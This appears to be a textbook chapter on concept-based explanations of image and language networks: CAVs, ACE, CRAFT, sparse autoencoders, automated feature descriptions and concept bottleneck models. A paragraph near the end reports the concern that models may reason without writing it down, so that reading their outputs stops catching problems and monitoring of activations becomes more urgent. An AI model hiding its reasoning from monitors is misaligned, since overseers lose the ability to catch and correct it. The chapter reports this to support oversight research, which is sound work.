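ConEx, TCAV and Network Dissection all need labelled images to connect activations to concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) changed those images while explaining the same network, a classifier trained to recognise 365 types of scene. It was explained once with the ADE20k part of the Broden dataset and once with the Pascal part.

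In one experiment, researchers predicted the network's output from the objects people had labelled in each picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the objects that best explained "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were a plaything and a road. The Pascal explanation for "corn field" included a dog. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

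The most troubling result is that CAVs for the same concept can differ greatly between datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. Most detected their concept well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. A class score could easily rise along one "ceiling" vector and fall along the other, and the user couldn't tell this from the concept's name.

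Part of the disagreement may come from the separators, since many different boundaries can separate two sets of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The experiment did not include differences of means, which might agree better. The datasets also differ in content, with dogs in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the classifier's training data. For the coffee classifier, that would mean recordings of pouring made with the same kind of sensor, worn the same way, in a similar kitchen.

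### Is a bathtub easier to recognise than a bathroom?

Explaining a network's prediction of "bathroom" by toilets and bathtubs suggests that the network first detects these objects and then infers the room. That would be surprising if the objects were harder to detect than the room. To find out whether they are, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from an image network's features. They measured success by normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between rare and common categories.

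The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its concepts: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

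Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they treat as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. In their experiments, concept explanations also gave people little advantage in predicting a classifier's output. I think "necessary" is too strong. The scene classifier learned its classes with all its layers, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of fixed features, so the comparison favours the classes. A network could also make good use of a poor bathtub detector by combining it with other poor detectors, such as those for tiles and taps. But if the best available detector for "screen door" hardly works, someone who explains "bathroom" by screen doors needs evidence that the network detects them at all.

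## Are concepts discovered without labels the ones people use?

Researchers can look for patterns that recur in a network's activations and then ask whether people have a name for them, rather than testing for a concept chosen in advance, such as screen doors. This avoids explaining a decision with a concept the network never represented, and it requires no labelled examples. But the algorithms find patterns using mathematical criteria that don't take into account what people recognise.

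### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time and needs only the trained classifier and some images of that class (50 were enough in the main experiments). ACE divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments can capture textures and large ones whole objects. It resizes each segment to the network's input size and records the activations in a late layer. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, and discards those far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is a candidate concept. Because a group is a set of example images, TCAV can score its importance as if a user had collected the examples.

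For the image network Inception-V3, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", above the ball. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of 50 training images of basketball. In another test, they pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class.

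The collages show that the network responds to the segments, but not that it does so because they depict jerseys. ACE outputs groups of pictures, and the researchers supplied the word "jersey". In an experiment described later, people easily spotted a segment that didn't belong to a group, but a group that looks consistent can still have several possible names, such as "jersey", "shiny cloth" or "large printed number".

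### Splitting activations into parts that add up

ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, even if the segment shows both a jersey and an arm. Fel, Picard and colleagues (*CRAFT*, 2022) also objected that ACE surrounds each segment with a filler value, which can distort the activations. Their method instead uses rectangular crops and lets each crop contain several concepts in different amounts. They take the crops from images the classifier assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because they aim to explain the classifier and not the labels.

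The activations of $n$ crops form a matrix $A$ with one row per crop and one column per feature map, averaged over positions. After a ReLU, no entry is negative. CRAFT approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices, also without negative entries:

$$(U,W)=\arg\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The factorisation minimises half the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space and a candidate concept. The entry $U_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in crop $i$. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another. For a new image, CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the amounts. If a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops with the highest amounts of it and factorise their activations in an earlier layer, which may separate the concept into simpler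 parts.

To score importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts by random numbers $M_1,\dots,M_r$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and lets the rest of the network compute an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $j$ is

$$S_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim j}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_j}(Y\mid M_{\sim j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim j}$ stands for all the random numbers except $M_j$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $j$ varies. Unlike a Shapley score, the index can reveal an interaction. If $Y=M_1M_2$, a smooth version of the "and" rule, each concept has an index of $4/7$, and the sum exceeds 1 because the interaction counts towards both. The smooth "or" rule gives the same two numbers, however, so a user still can't tell which rule the network follows.

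Fel and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how fast the class score changed. The score changed faster when they followed the Sobol ranking than when they followed TCAV's. They also applied CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 had labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked to them like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

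Different sets of concepts can fit the same activations equally well. Suppose two crops have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). An exact factorisation could use the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes each crop a mixture of both, or (2, 1) and (1, 2), which makes each crop a pure case of one concept. Both factorisations have zero error, so we can't choose between them by fit alone, but a person looking at the crops might find only one set of concepts meaningful.

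### Sparse autoencoders

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as forms of dictionary learning, which approximates activations by combining directions from a learned list. An SAE's list usually has more entries than the layer has units, but the SAE uses only a few of them for each input. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has units, so a list of this kind is a natural way to represent them.

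The encoder turns the activations $a$ into a code $z$ with one number per feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from the code:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$L=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_j$ of feature $j$, usually with length 1. A common variant, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

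An SAE does not rank its features by importance for a decision. For that, researchers remove a feature and watch the output. If $h_c(a)$ is the class score that the rest of the network computes from $a$, the effect of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=h_c(a)-h_c(a-z_jd_j)$$

A large $I_j$ means that this direction mattered for this input, whatever name someone has given it.

### Why the training objective can favour the wrong features

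In the two-unit layer of the coffee classifier from earlier, twisting and pouring together gave the activations (1, 0). A dictionary with the directions for twisting, pouring and stirring reconstructs (1, 0) exactly from two features with activation 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A fourth feature with the direction (1, 0), active only when the wearer both twists and pours, would give the same reconstruction on its own, at a penalty of $\lambda$. If the two movements often occur together, training favours the fourth feature, even if people think of them as separate actions. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this feature composition in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*.

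Conversely, a larger dictionary can split what a smaller one represented with a single feature into several, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that an SAE for a language model had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". They do not consider this much of a problem, since both features are easy to identify and a user can combine them.

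Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate in some cases where it should, because a more specific feature's direction already includes the general one. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of "short". So the model still used the information that the word starts with S, even though the "starts with S" feature was inactive.

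Absorption happens because it lowers the penalty. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for a general property and a special case that never occurs without it. If each has its own feature, the special case activates both at 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature with direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and activation $\sqrt2$ produces the same sum, $p+c$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. An SAE for the coffee classifier could therefore have a "pouring" feature that is active for jugs and bottles but not for kettles. Someone who saw it inactive for a kettle would wrongly conclude that the classifier had missed the pouring. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger dictionaries and sparser codes.

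Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out these problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to happen in real networks. They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features. All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, because missing a rare one adds little to the average error.

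### Matching features to labelled attributes

Klotz and colleagues tested SAEs against concepts that people had labelled in images. The images were bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

For each attribute, they looked for features that were active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the rest. Precision $P$ is the share of a feature's images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of the attribute's images on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

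$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With $\beta<1$, precision counts for more than recall.

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. Feature A is active on 50 of them and on no other images, perhaps because it responds only to birds facing left. Feature B is active on the other 50. Feature C is active on all 100, but also on 100 images without stripes.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
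| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| A or B active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single feature scores above 0.67, although A and B together identify the attribute perfectly. Klotz and colleagues therefore built small groups of features. Their procedure picks the feature that best matches the attribute, removes the images it covers, and repeats this on the remaining images until another feature no longer raises the group's F1 score. In most experiments they allowed up to three features per group. The score used to pick features also matters. In the table, A and C have the same F1 score, and if the procedure starts with C, adding A or B doesn't help. A has the higher F0.5 score, so selecting by F0.5 picks A first and then B. In the experiments, selecting by F0.5 tended to give the best matches, and groups matched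 the labels better than single features did.

Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance because they contain more features. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even the best SAEs scored well below a linear classifier trained directly on the labels, so the image models contained information about the attributes that the SAEs had not isolated in a few features.

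Some of the mismatches look like near misses. Features matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts. For "sports ball", the images that most activated the matched feature all showed tennis, and one contained no visible ball. Anyone who saw only the images with visible balls would have thought the label "sports ball" was right.

### Changing one attribute

A feature that represents tennis can match the concept "sports ball" without representing balls. To distinguish such features from ones that do represent balls, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute. For 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, they instructed the generator to change an attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, while preserving the bird's identity, pose and background. For 2,534 pairs of scenes, the generator removed one kind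 of object. People checked every pair of scenes, but only those bird pairs that an automatic check had flagged. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged bird pairs.

A group of features counts as active if at least one of them is. For each pair, $\delta$ is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 otherwise. The TAPAScore is

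$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average $\delta$ for the group matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for the one matched to the removed attribute. If the "spotted" groups came on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" groups went off in 40%, with no changes the other way, the score would be 1. The scenes involve only removals, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0.

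Before using the two measures, Klotz and colleagues confirmed that both could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. The TAPAScore fell to almost zero without training. Some established measures failed this test. A popular monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a feature, hardly changed. Another established measure, which tracks how well the code preserves the neighbourhoods of images, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

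The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. For CLIP and the bird photographs, the results were as follows:

| Type of SAE | How it limits activity | Best match with labels at | Response to edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | Keeps the largest activations for each image | 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations in a batch of images | 512 | Rises and falls with the match |
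| Matryoshka | Trains smaller dictionaries nested in larger ones | 256 | Rises and falls with the match |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | 4,096 | Roughly stable |

TopK is the clearest case of features that match the labels better but respond less reliably when the attribute changes. The largest dictionaries of every type except Matryoshka showed the same pattern on the scenes, possibly because large dictionaries have features for particular species. A feature for a species with a spotted breast would predict "spotted breast" well in ordinary photographs, but it might not change when an edit removes only the spots. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

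They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. That advice may not apply in other settings, since the decline was milder with DINOv2, whose Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest dictionary sizes. On new bird images, reconstruction error also grew with dictionary size for two of the four SAE types, which suggests that the SAEs had too little data for so many features.

Klotz and colleagues also measured how often an edit switched the groups for attributes that it should have left alone. The rate was 12% for scenes and 21% for birds, which they call low. The rate for birds is high for an edit meant to change nothing else, although some of the changes may come from the image generator. Finally, as with Network Dissection, a feature gets no credit for matching a concept that isn't on the list of labels.

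### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues used stronger baselines than an untrained SAE, fixing one part of the SAE at random and training the rest. Their experiments were on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. One variant had random feature directions, another had directions that could move only slightly from their random starting points, and a third had a random encoder, the part that largely determines what activates each feature. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer.

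| | Variance captured | Detecting a concept with one feature | Changing one fact and no others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with nearly fixed directions also scored 0.88 on a test of automatic descriptions (covered in the next section), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests do not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

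That conclusion is sound, but their statement that the random variants "match" trained SAEs goes too far. No single variant came close in every column. Across three layers and several SAE types, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts. The strongest variant is also partly trained. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves room for a learned component of length up to 0.6, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a random starting point, so a feature could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction the model uses.

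Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also compared pictures that activated trained and random features of CLIP, and found a clear difference in only some layers. Running the bird edits on partly random SAEs would be more informative, since a completely untrained SAE failed that test.

### Do the same features return?

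In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. If SAEs uncovered the features a network uses, separate runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the features as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

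The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For BatchTopK SAEs, 2% of the features closely matched one in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, when reconstruction was about as good as the reference's. Looser matches were poor evidence of a shared concept. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from one SAE responded to medical words and the feature from the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

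In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that returned in other runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Those that did not return had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Groups of unstable features can also span the same low-dimensional space in different runs. For example, two runs might produce the same plane in the activation space but different axes within it. This makes the instability less worrying when studying what the network represents, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision using one of those axes.

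### What sparse autoencoders find in image networks

Better training can make features more consistent. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) added a penalty to TopK SAEs for activations outside the $k$ largest. For an image classifier with $k=32$, the average share of a feature's images that came from its most frequent class rose from 24% to 38%, while reconstruction quality stayed almost the same. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well but differ considerably in how closely their features follow human categories. Class purity is a narrow standard, though, because a perfect feature for stripes would respond to zebras, tigers and many other classes.

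Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for broader categories. They trained SAEs on every layer of DINOv2 and listed the classes of photographs that activated each feature. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all of those classes in WordNet, a hierarchical database of words, and calculated how much of that category the feature covered. Coverage was above 99% for 479 SAE features. The same number of random directions produced 6 such cases, and DINOv2's own units produced none.

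Some of these features may respond to a single class, which gives full coverage automatically. But in one late layer alone, 90 features each covered several classes and exactly matched a category such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Random directions almost never do this, and nobody gave the SAEs the categories. The 479 features are still only about 0.1% of the 491,520 that Olson and colleagues examined. Most of the others may have no human name, or they may represent parts, colours and textures, which a hierarchy of object classes cannot identify.

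## Can a description in words say what a unit responds to?

WordNet can name a feature only if it matches a category of objects, but a sentence can be more specific. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. Programs can now write descriptions like this for single units and for SAE features. Some work from the inputs that activate a unit most, and others from the effect of amplifying the unit.

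### Captions and word lists

MILAN, a program by Hernandez and colleagues, collects the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. It then writes a caption describing what those regions have in common. To collect training data, the researchers showed people such regions for about 20,000 units and asked three people per unit what the regions shared.

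A program that picked the most likely caption would tend to choose vague ones. MILAN instead looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

where $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe the regions $E$ in this way, $p(d)$ is the probability of the same description for any unit, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Suppose that "grass" has a probability of 0.30 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.15 and 0.001. The scores are −0.74 and −0.52, so the specific description wins although it is only half as likely.

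Hernandez and colleagues compared the captions with people's descriptions, scoring how similar they were in meaning. For an AlexNet that MILAN had not seen in training, the similarity was 0.38, compared with 0.34 when the program just chose the most likely caption and 0.24 for the labels from Network Dissection. These scores measure how closely MILAN imitates a person looking at the same 15 images. If the images mislead people, a caption that is wrong in the same way will score well. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that the method is reliable.

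*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, notes that MILAN's need for hand-collected captions limits it to similar tasks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids that need by using CLIP, which can score how well any text fits any image. The user supplies unlabelled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP turns image $i$ into a vector $I_i$ and word $m$ into a vector $T_m$, and the product $I_i\cdot T_m$ is their score. The program also records the unit's average activation on each image, then picks the word whose scores across the images best match those activations.

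The definition of "best matches" makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are the class names. Cosine similarity over all the images found the right name for 15.9% of the units, and the best measure found it for 95.0%. The best measure uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most and, like MILAN, penalises words that fit many units. Output units are the easiest case, though, because training makes each respond to one class, and here the list contained all the correct names. Oikarinen and Weng judged 65.5% of the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units to be a good match.

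CLIP can supply a name for something the images do not show. Using a set of small photographs without any dogs, the program found the right breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds, but nobody could have checked those names by looking at the photographs. The program also depends on what CLIP has learned, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail for specialised networks, such as ones that classify astronomical images. It cannot describe the coffee classifier's units because CLIP accepts only images and text.

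### Amplifying a feature

A vision-language model consists of an image network and a language model that takes in the network's activations, so that it can answer questions about a picture. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use this connection to describe SAE features of the image network. They start with a blank white image and add the feature's direction $d$ to the activations $h_j$ at every position $j$ of one layer:

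$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then ask the language model what the image shows. Since the image is blank, the answer should depend on the feature, and random directions did produce much worse descriptions. For one feature, a description based on the images that activate it most strongly was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". This kind of intervention, called steering, gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

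A caption summarises what activates the feature, while steering shows how the later parts of the model use it. The two descriptions can differ even when both are accurate, particularly because adding a direction to a blank image may create activations that no photograph would. They are still useful checks on each other, as Ferrando and colleagues found that captions tended to score better when steering had produced a similar description. The best descriptions came from combining the methods by amplifying the feature while the model processed the five images that activated it most.

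Steering requires a language model that has already learned to use the network's activations. Most classifiers, including the coffee classifier, have no such language model attached.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

If a description is right, someone who reads it should be able to predict when the unit will be active. The autointerpretability score tests this with language models in place of readers. One model sees some inputs with the unit's activations and writes a description. A second model, which may be a copy of the first, sees only the description and new inputs, and predicts the activations. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $p_i$:

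$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are the averages. Bills and colleagues introduced the score in 2023 for units in language models.

The table gives an example with an imaginary feature that responds to the colour green. It shows the feature's activations on six image patches and the predictions from three descriptions.

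| Patch | True activation | "Green" | "Leaves and grass" | "Plants and birds" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaf | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Grass | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Green parrot's wing | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Brown sparrow's wing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1** | **0.71** | **0.71** |

"Green" gets a perfect score although its predictions are too high, because correlation ignores scale. The other two descriptions get equal, lower scores, one because it misses the parrot and the other because it wrongly includes the sparrow. If the parrot were not among the test inputs, "leaves and grass" would also score 1. The score can therefore rule out a wrong description only if the test inputs include a case where that description fails.

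A high score doesn't show that the network uses the feature either, since one of the partly random SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues also did well on a related test.

### From text to images

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the score to images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. They gave a language model the captions from five images that strongly activated an SAE feature, along with the feature's activation on each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it write a one-sentence description of the feature. The same model then used this description to predict the feature's activation on 160 new patches, from five other strongly activating images and five random ones.

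For one feature, the description was "green vegetation", with a focus on the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The model often predicted 8 or 9 where the true activation was 5, but the score was still 0.76. In a separate check on 100 features, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on the content of the captions.

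To test whether the score reflects human judgement, the researchers recruited 21 people and used the answers of 16, excluding those whose descriptions were missing or too vague. The participants did the same task for two features, but looked at the images directly and used a scale from 0 to 2. Most recognised the features as branches and water. For branches, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true activations, compared with 0.66 for the language model. For water, the correlation was 0.63 for the participants and 0.88 for the model.

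Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the scores image by image. On the 14 images where the feature was active, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that people and the model found the same images difficult. The correlation is weak evidence that the score can distinguish readable features from unreadable ones, because both features in the study were readable.

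### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then trained 27 SAEs, combining three types of SAE with three image networks and three sets of photographs. They compared the autointerpretability score with reconstruction quality, measures of the dictionary's structure, and the monosemanticity score, which is based on image similarity. The autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any of the others. Most of the others did not correlate strongly with one another, and two of the three strong correlations ran in the opposite direction to the one expected. These four SAEs show how far the measures can diverge:

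| SAE type, image network, photographs | Reconstruction ($R^2$) | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, ViT, birds | 0.96 | 0.106 | 0.16 |
| TopK, ViT, birds | 0.95 | 0.058 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit, DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| Matching pursuit, ViT, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.42 |

The first SAE had the highest monosemanticity of all 27, and the third had the highest autointerpretability. The fourth had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest autointerpretability. Even whether SAEs help depends on the measure. In all four DINOv2 layers tested, the SAE's features had higher autointerpretability than the network's own units but lower monosemanticity.

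Part of this disagreement comes from how they computed monosemanticity. With activations $a_i$ scaled from 0 to 1 and $s_{il}$ as the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, their formula is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne l}a_i\,a_l\,s_{il}$$

This formula averages over all pairs of images, including those that don't activate the feature. A feature that is fully active on 1% of the images, all nearly identical, scores only about 0.0001, while one that is fully active on every image scores 0.1 if the images' average similarity is 0.1. The formula gives higher scores to features that are active often, so the matching pursuit SAEs, which use only 100 of their 12,288 features per patch, were bound to score low.

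The other SAEs were hardly sparse. The standard ones had about half of their features active on a typical patch and the TopK ones about a fifth, so their low scores may be weak evidence about SAEs as researchers normally train them. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, a low autointerpretability score can also result from a bad caption, because the language model is not given the image. Their conclusion that none of these measures is enough on its own still seems right, since good reconstruction did not guarantee features that a language model could describe.

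### Fluent descriptions that mislead

A description can fit a unit's strongest inputs and fail on the rest. If a unit in the coffee classifier responds strongly to unscrewing lids and weakly to turning keys, the 15 strongest recordings may all show lids, and "unscrewing a lid" would describe them perfectly but miss the keys. Oikarinen and Weng note that some units behave differently at different levels of activation, and that current methods, including their own, mostly miss this. Even among the strongest inputs, MILAN can miss part of a pattern. For example, its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. To detect descriptions that fit only the strongest inputs, a tester can choose inputs from the whole range of activations and check the predictions at each level. Chiaburu and colleagues do this only in part, because they add random images to the strongest ones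 but don't deliberately sample the middle of the range.

Other descriptions are too broad. In a comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, one version of MILAN labelled a unit for buses "vehicles". Anyone looking at pictures of buses would accept that label, because it is true of every picture. Ferrando and colleagues use a test that can detect this problem. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and they calculate the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For "vehicles", the generator would also draw cars and lorries, which would not activate a bus feature. For SAE features of the vision-language model Gemma 3, the probability was 0.68 with steering, 0.79 with captions based on the strongest images, and 0.84 with the combined method. But the test does not detect descriptions that are too narrow. "Red double-decker bus" would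 pass for a feature that responds to all buses, so testers also need real photographs of other buses.

The hardest fault to notice is a description of something that merely accompanies the cause. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which steering and captioning differed most on a test of whether the described object overlaps the active region. For 125 of these features in the vision-language model InternVL3, captioning described an animal while steering described the background. The captioning model had seen whole images with the active regions highlighted. When the researchers hid everything outside those regions, the number fell to 19. The fault is probably less common overall, because these features are not a random sample.

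Testing with generated pictures would not reliably reveal this fault. A picture generated from "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" contains a branch, so it would activate a branch feature even though the description is mainly about a bird. Hiding the surroundings doesn't help when the two candidate concepts occupy the same place, as greenness and leaves do. A tester then has to change one and keep the other, for example by making the leaf brown, and see whether the activation falls. Klotz and colleagues made paired images of this kind for bird attributes.

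Researchers at Anthropic have trained language models to translate whole activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one model describes an activation and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful or interpretable descriptions, but the paper's evaluations found that descriptions became more informative during training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and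 deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

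## What changes when a classifier must predict through named concepts?

The methods so far attach names to a classifier after training, and any of those names can be wrong. Developers can instead choose the names first and require the classifier to use them. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), one part of the network predicts named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the class from those concepts alone. For the coffee classifier, the concepts might be "opened a jar", "poured water" and "stirred". The predicted concepts also serve as the explanation, but their values may still not match what their names suggest.

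### Two stages and three ways to train them

The current form of the idea comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into one value per concept, and a class predictor $f$ turns these values into a class:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

In independent training, $g$ learns from inputs that people have labelled with concepts, and $f$ learns separately from the true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

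$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors about the class $y_i$, $L_C$ penalises errors about concept $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. At $\lambda=0$ the middle layer can hold anything, and the model is an ordinary network.

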